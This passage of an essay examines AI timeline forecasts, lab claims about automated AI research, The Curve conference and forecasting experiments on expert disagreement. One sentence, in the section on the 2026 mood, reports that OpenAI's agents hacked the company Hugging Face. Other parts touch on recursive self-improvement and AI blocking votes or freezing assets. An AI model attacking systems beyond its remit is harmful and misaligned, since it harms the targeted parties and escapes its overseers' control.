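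In the LessWrong thread, Ryan Greenblatt had anticipated the problem of defining a breakthrough. He suggested that the missing pieces might look like no more of a breakthrough than putting a language model in an agent loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Second Thoughts now lists this kind of agent software and general-purpose models as the two things driving most current progress. If agent software counts as a breakthrough, Newman's target of one a year looks much easier to reach.

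### What the labs report about AI research

Newman's list leaves out the most important question, how much AI speeds up AI research, because he wasn't sure outsiders could see the answer. The labs have since begun publishing some of it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned at the time about the dangers of faster progress. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory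 safety rules.

The intern resembles a test that Kokotajlo proposed to Ruthenis in January 2025. Kokotajlo would give an AI his notes on a safety research project, talk to it for 20 minutes a day, and get back the results and a write-up. Ruthenis answered that even this would be a task of fixed length, which a model might manage with learned routines that don't generalize. He would have taken success as some evidence that AI can speed up research, but not necessarily that current methods lead to AGI.

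Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Coding is only part of research, and more code isn't necessarily more useful code, so this figure isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's tenfold speedup. If coding were half of the work and AI made it eight times faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of about 1.8, just under the factor of two in Newman's slow scenario. If coding were three quarters of the work, the speedup would be about 2.9.

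Anthropic's forecast is cautious. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement, describes three scenarios from the company. Anthropic thinks the most likely one is that AI keeps accelerating software engineering while people stay in control of model research and development. Many observers quoted in the article stressed that agents that still depend on engineers to organize, direct and evaluate their work are far from self-improvement.

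In November 2025, the few reports Newman had from inside the labs suggested that the methods of the hyperproductive programmers he had described had not caught on there. His view had changed by May 2026, when Second Thoughts called 2026 the year in which AI seemed to be starting to accelerate its own development. He attributed OpenAI and Anthropic's lead to early success, which had brought them money, customers and talented staff, as it has for many technology companies. He did not think AI's acceleration of its own development explained the lead, since AI tools had been too weak to matter much until recently.

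That article was the second in a series on the state of AI. The first covered the pace of change, and Newman planned further parts on AI's impact, its politics and how individuals should respond. He gave no new date for AGI in the second, but he expected AI capabilities to keep advancing indefinitely, though a chip shortage might slow them. He thought the current picture would probably last a few years unless robots began automating physical labor broadly, automated research set off an intelligence explosion, or something like a US ban on data centers intervened.

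### The 2023 doubts about week-long projects

In comments posted as snewman in 2023, Newman thought AI was unlikely to handle week-long software projects in practical use by 2027, and he suspected that even debugging complex code might require full AGI. He may have been too pessimistic, since OpenAI's research intern can already do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

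Progress on long tasks may also have been faster than the trend Newman cited in August 2025. At that time, AI could complete software tasks that took people about two hours, and that length was doubling every seven months, or perhaps every four on recent data. By September 2026, the length would be about seven hours at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. OpenAI's "several days" would exceed both if it means three or more working days. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's system works under human direction, while the trend, from the evaluation group METR, is for tasks that AI completes successfully half the time.

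Kokotajlo was closer to right about how this would happen. The journals, plans and automatic tests that programmers now give their agents are the kind of workaround he had thought might be enough. Newman's stricter standard is that an AI independently completes 80% of real tasks of a given length, and no AI has yet been shown to meet it for tasks that take a week.

### Whether forecasters have moved closer

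Opinion on AI timelines has swung back and forth. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers and AI risk, short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models, skepticism returned in the second half of 2025, and early 2026 brought a sudden run of predictions that an intelligence explosion was imminent. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion has been much more erratic than the technology, which has become a bit more useful every month.

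Ege Erdil's estimates have become steadily earlier. In late 2023 he estimated that remote work would be automated in about 2063, and in spring 2025 he changed that to about 2045. In November 2026, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a different target from the automation of remote work and, if anything, a harder one.

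Patel has shortened his timeline more. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He and Erdil have both shortened their timelines but still disagree by about a decade.

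A major reason Patel changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Newman's slow scenario allowed for that kind of progress, since a machine can often check whether a proof or an answer is right. Parts of AI research are similar, because a lab can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. It is harder to check whether a lab has chosen the right method to try at full scale, and Ruthenis had argued that this choice and computing power are what limit the labs.

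## Bringing the disagreeing experts together

When Newman set out his five questions in Second Thoughts in late 2024, he was also launching AI Soup, a project to organize discussions of them among experts. He thought people who were arguing about facts could pool their expertise and look for ways to combine progress with safety. Readers can also use the questions on their own by asking which answers a writer's policy position depends on.

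The Golden Gate Institute for AI, which Newman announced in spring 2025, has much the same purpose. He wrote in Second Thoughts that AI was moving too fast for experts to reach a consensus or for other people to keep up. He thought decision-makers could not tell what to do while experts talked past one another, and that the confusion was already causing unnecessary fights and bad decisions. His example was the failure to adopt basic transparency measures, which would have helped inform later choices. He also thought too little information passed between groups, because people spend most of their time with others who share their field, viewpoint and incentives.

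Newman's two partners were Rachel Weinberg, who had founded and run a conference called The Curve, and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a social impact investment fund and advised nonprofits on AI. Newman became chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman chief executive, and Weinberg director of events.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI works on four subjects: timelines and capabilities, economic impacts, democracy and governance, and how to realize AI's benefits. For each meeting, the staff choose a topic and a group, prepare, and lead a discussion with a specific goal. They publish the results as often as they can. One result was a post on the range of human activities that AI was not yet very good at. Newman also promised an article contrasting AI 2027, Situational Awareness, Erdil and Besiroglu's view, and AI as Normal Technology. Second Thoughts has since published separate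 analyses of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology.

### The Curve

Weinberg first held The Curve in November 2024, before the Institute existed. The event brought together 220 people, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025). They came from AI labs, Washington think tanks, start-ups, universities and safety organizations, and discussed timelines, risk management, software vulnerabilities and national security, among other topics. Dean Ball debated legal liability for AI models.

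Participants praised the event, but their praise isn't evidence that they came to agree. Dave Kasten, a policy consultant, said he now understood in much more detail the views of people as different as Kokotajlo, Ball and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, but he did not mention changing his own view. Another participant, Nathan Young, listed things he had changed his mind about after talking to people outside his usual circles. Newman linked to the list but did not describe its contents.

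About 350 people came in October 2025. The organizers encourage attendees to skip sessions and talk to each other. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so speakers can go beyond their public positions.

Afterwards the Institute asked several attendees for their impressions and published them in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, was surprised that leaders on both the left and the right shared her worry about how much AI assistants will know about their users. Clark saw a possible coalition between Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard dozens of ideas that her union might use in its training. Attendees had found unexpected allies, but none of those published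 reported a new estimate of when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, described the disagreement differently from Newman. She thought the people most afraid of AI and those most hopeful about it often start from the same facts but differ in their sense of pace, control and trust. Pace is the kind of factual question Newman has in mind, but trust is harder to resolve with evidence about AI, since someone can accept every number in a lab's safety report and still not trust the lab.

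Distrust also got in the way of a possible deal. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Anton Leicht describes a "grand bargain" that people discussed at the 2025 conference. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, would get a federal law overriding many of the state rules they dislike. Few of the people Leicht talked to would have turned down this deal, but each camp wondered whether the other was sincere, and many of them had fought each other over SB 1047.

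A more direct test of Newman's approach came at the same conference, when Sayash Kapoor and the lead author of AI 2027 discussed what they agreed on. The writer Eli Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that both thought the size of coding tasks AI can do independently might quadruple within a year. That means doubling every six months, slightly faster than the seven-month trend Newman had cited that August. They also agreed that a big gap separates progress in a lab from use in the real world, but they still disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Pariser concluded that people often think the normal-technology view predicts slower progress than its authors expect.

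The mood was darker by October 2026. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a friendly event with an undercurrent of dread "bordering on panic". One panel began with a scenario in which AI agents write most of a lab's code in early 2027, run most of its experiments by mid-year and set its research agenda by the end of the year. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline unless something changed.

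Helen Toner, who runs CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave a longer estimate of perhaps five to ten years for what she called minimum viable superintelligence. This would be AI that can work autonomously for long periods and keep learning. In 2025 she argued that AI might always be "jagged", meaning good at some tasks and bad at others that seem no harder. In 2026 she argued that even a jagged system could be enormously powerful, and that it might not matter if AI still could not braid a child's hair.

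The conference probably did not cause this change in mood. The journalist Casey Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, attributes the new urgency to OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face, and to reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Erdil and Patel shortened their timelines over the same period, and people who did not attend The Curve could see the same evidence.

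Newton also heard several speakers say that the world may need to limit how intelligent AI systems can become. He found the apparent agreement newsworthy, though the speakers offered few details and nobody yet has the means to enforce such a limit. He could not name them because of the Chatham House Rule. The rule helps people speak frankly, but it makes agreement hard for outsiders to assess because they can't tell whether the speakers previously disagreed.

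### Who is invited

The guests span a wide political range. Speakers in 2026 included the president of a large union, the head of AI policy at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and Yoshua Bengio, who has urged caution about AI. They also included Tyler Cowen, whose modest growth estimate Newman had quoted in his first question.

Participants' views vary less on how much AI matters. On the Golden Gate Institute for AI's website for the event, *The Curve*, the organizers say that all participants expect AI to be a transformative technology. That excludes people who think AI is mostly hype, which is one possible answer to Newman's first question. Any agreement at The Curve that AI will have a large effect may therefore only reflect how the organizers chose the participants.

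There is a case for selecting attendees carefully. In *reflections on the curve 2025* (2025), an attendee who helped run the event wrote that doing so made people comfortable enough to let their guard down, so members of opposing camps got to know each other. The writer guessed that this was the conference's most important effect. A more open event might include more skeptics but make conversation less frank.

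### Measuring whether anyone moves

Finding out whether discussion changes people's estimates requires recording the estimates before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2023 experiment with a skeptical group and a worried group, and both groups' estimates barely changed. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, while the worried group consisted of specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

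Some of the small changes in people's estimates had little to do with the discussions. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, three of them partly because policymakers and the public had given AI risk attention since the release of GPT-4. Besides the crux about dangerous abilities, one informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about extinction or collapse in this century. They disagreed because the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

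The same institute also looked for cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and for plausible events that would significantly change their answer. They turned the events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The score combines both estimates, so an event scores low if it is almost impossible or would change nobody's mind.

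Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This supports Newman's belief that careful work can find better questions than public debate does. But the best of them was worth only 3.55% of the maximum score. That question was whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets or block the votes of a substantial part of a country's population.

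McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that the superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, while the experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had solved alignment. If so, the two sides are partly waiting for different evidence. Newman did not give probabilities for his nine indicators, so they cannot be ranked this way.

### What AI 2027 and its critics agree on

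The joint statement in Asterisk came partly from conversations at The Curve. In July 2025 Kapoor, the researcher Nicholas Carlini and one of the AI 2027 authors spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft of the statement after talking to both sides at the workshop, at The Curve and elsewhere.

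The statement covers forecasts as well as the policies the two sides agree on. Both sides use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, they expect AI to spread fairly gradually, with people moving to other tasks as AI takes over theirs. They agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI's advances in mathematics in 2026 already make that last forecast look too cautious.

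Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight. They disagree about what a high score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so an AI could fix software bugs better than any person and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 authors also see a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They consider some tests of research and software skills important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

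They also disagree about whether automated AI research could produce strong AGI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. When the statement appeared, three of the AI 2027 authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

If two camps make the same predictions about the next few years, events in those years are unlikely to bring them closer to agreement. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%, and both think some event is 50% likely by 2030. They move to 30% and 1.5% if it happens, and to 10% and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap starts at 19 points and becomes either 28.5 or 9.5, which still averages 19. One outcome may narrow the gap a lot, but the average gap cannot shrink when both people give the event the same odds.

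The statement is useful even though neither side gave up its position. A legislator can see from it that both camps support stronger protections for whistleblowers, and that rising benchmark scores alone won't show which camp is right. The authors said they were still working together on measures that would show earlier which of their two futures is happening. To bring the camps closer on average, such a measure would have to track something they already predict differently, and the CSET workshop could not find one that did.
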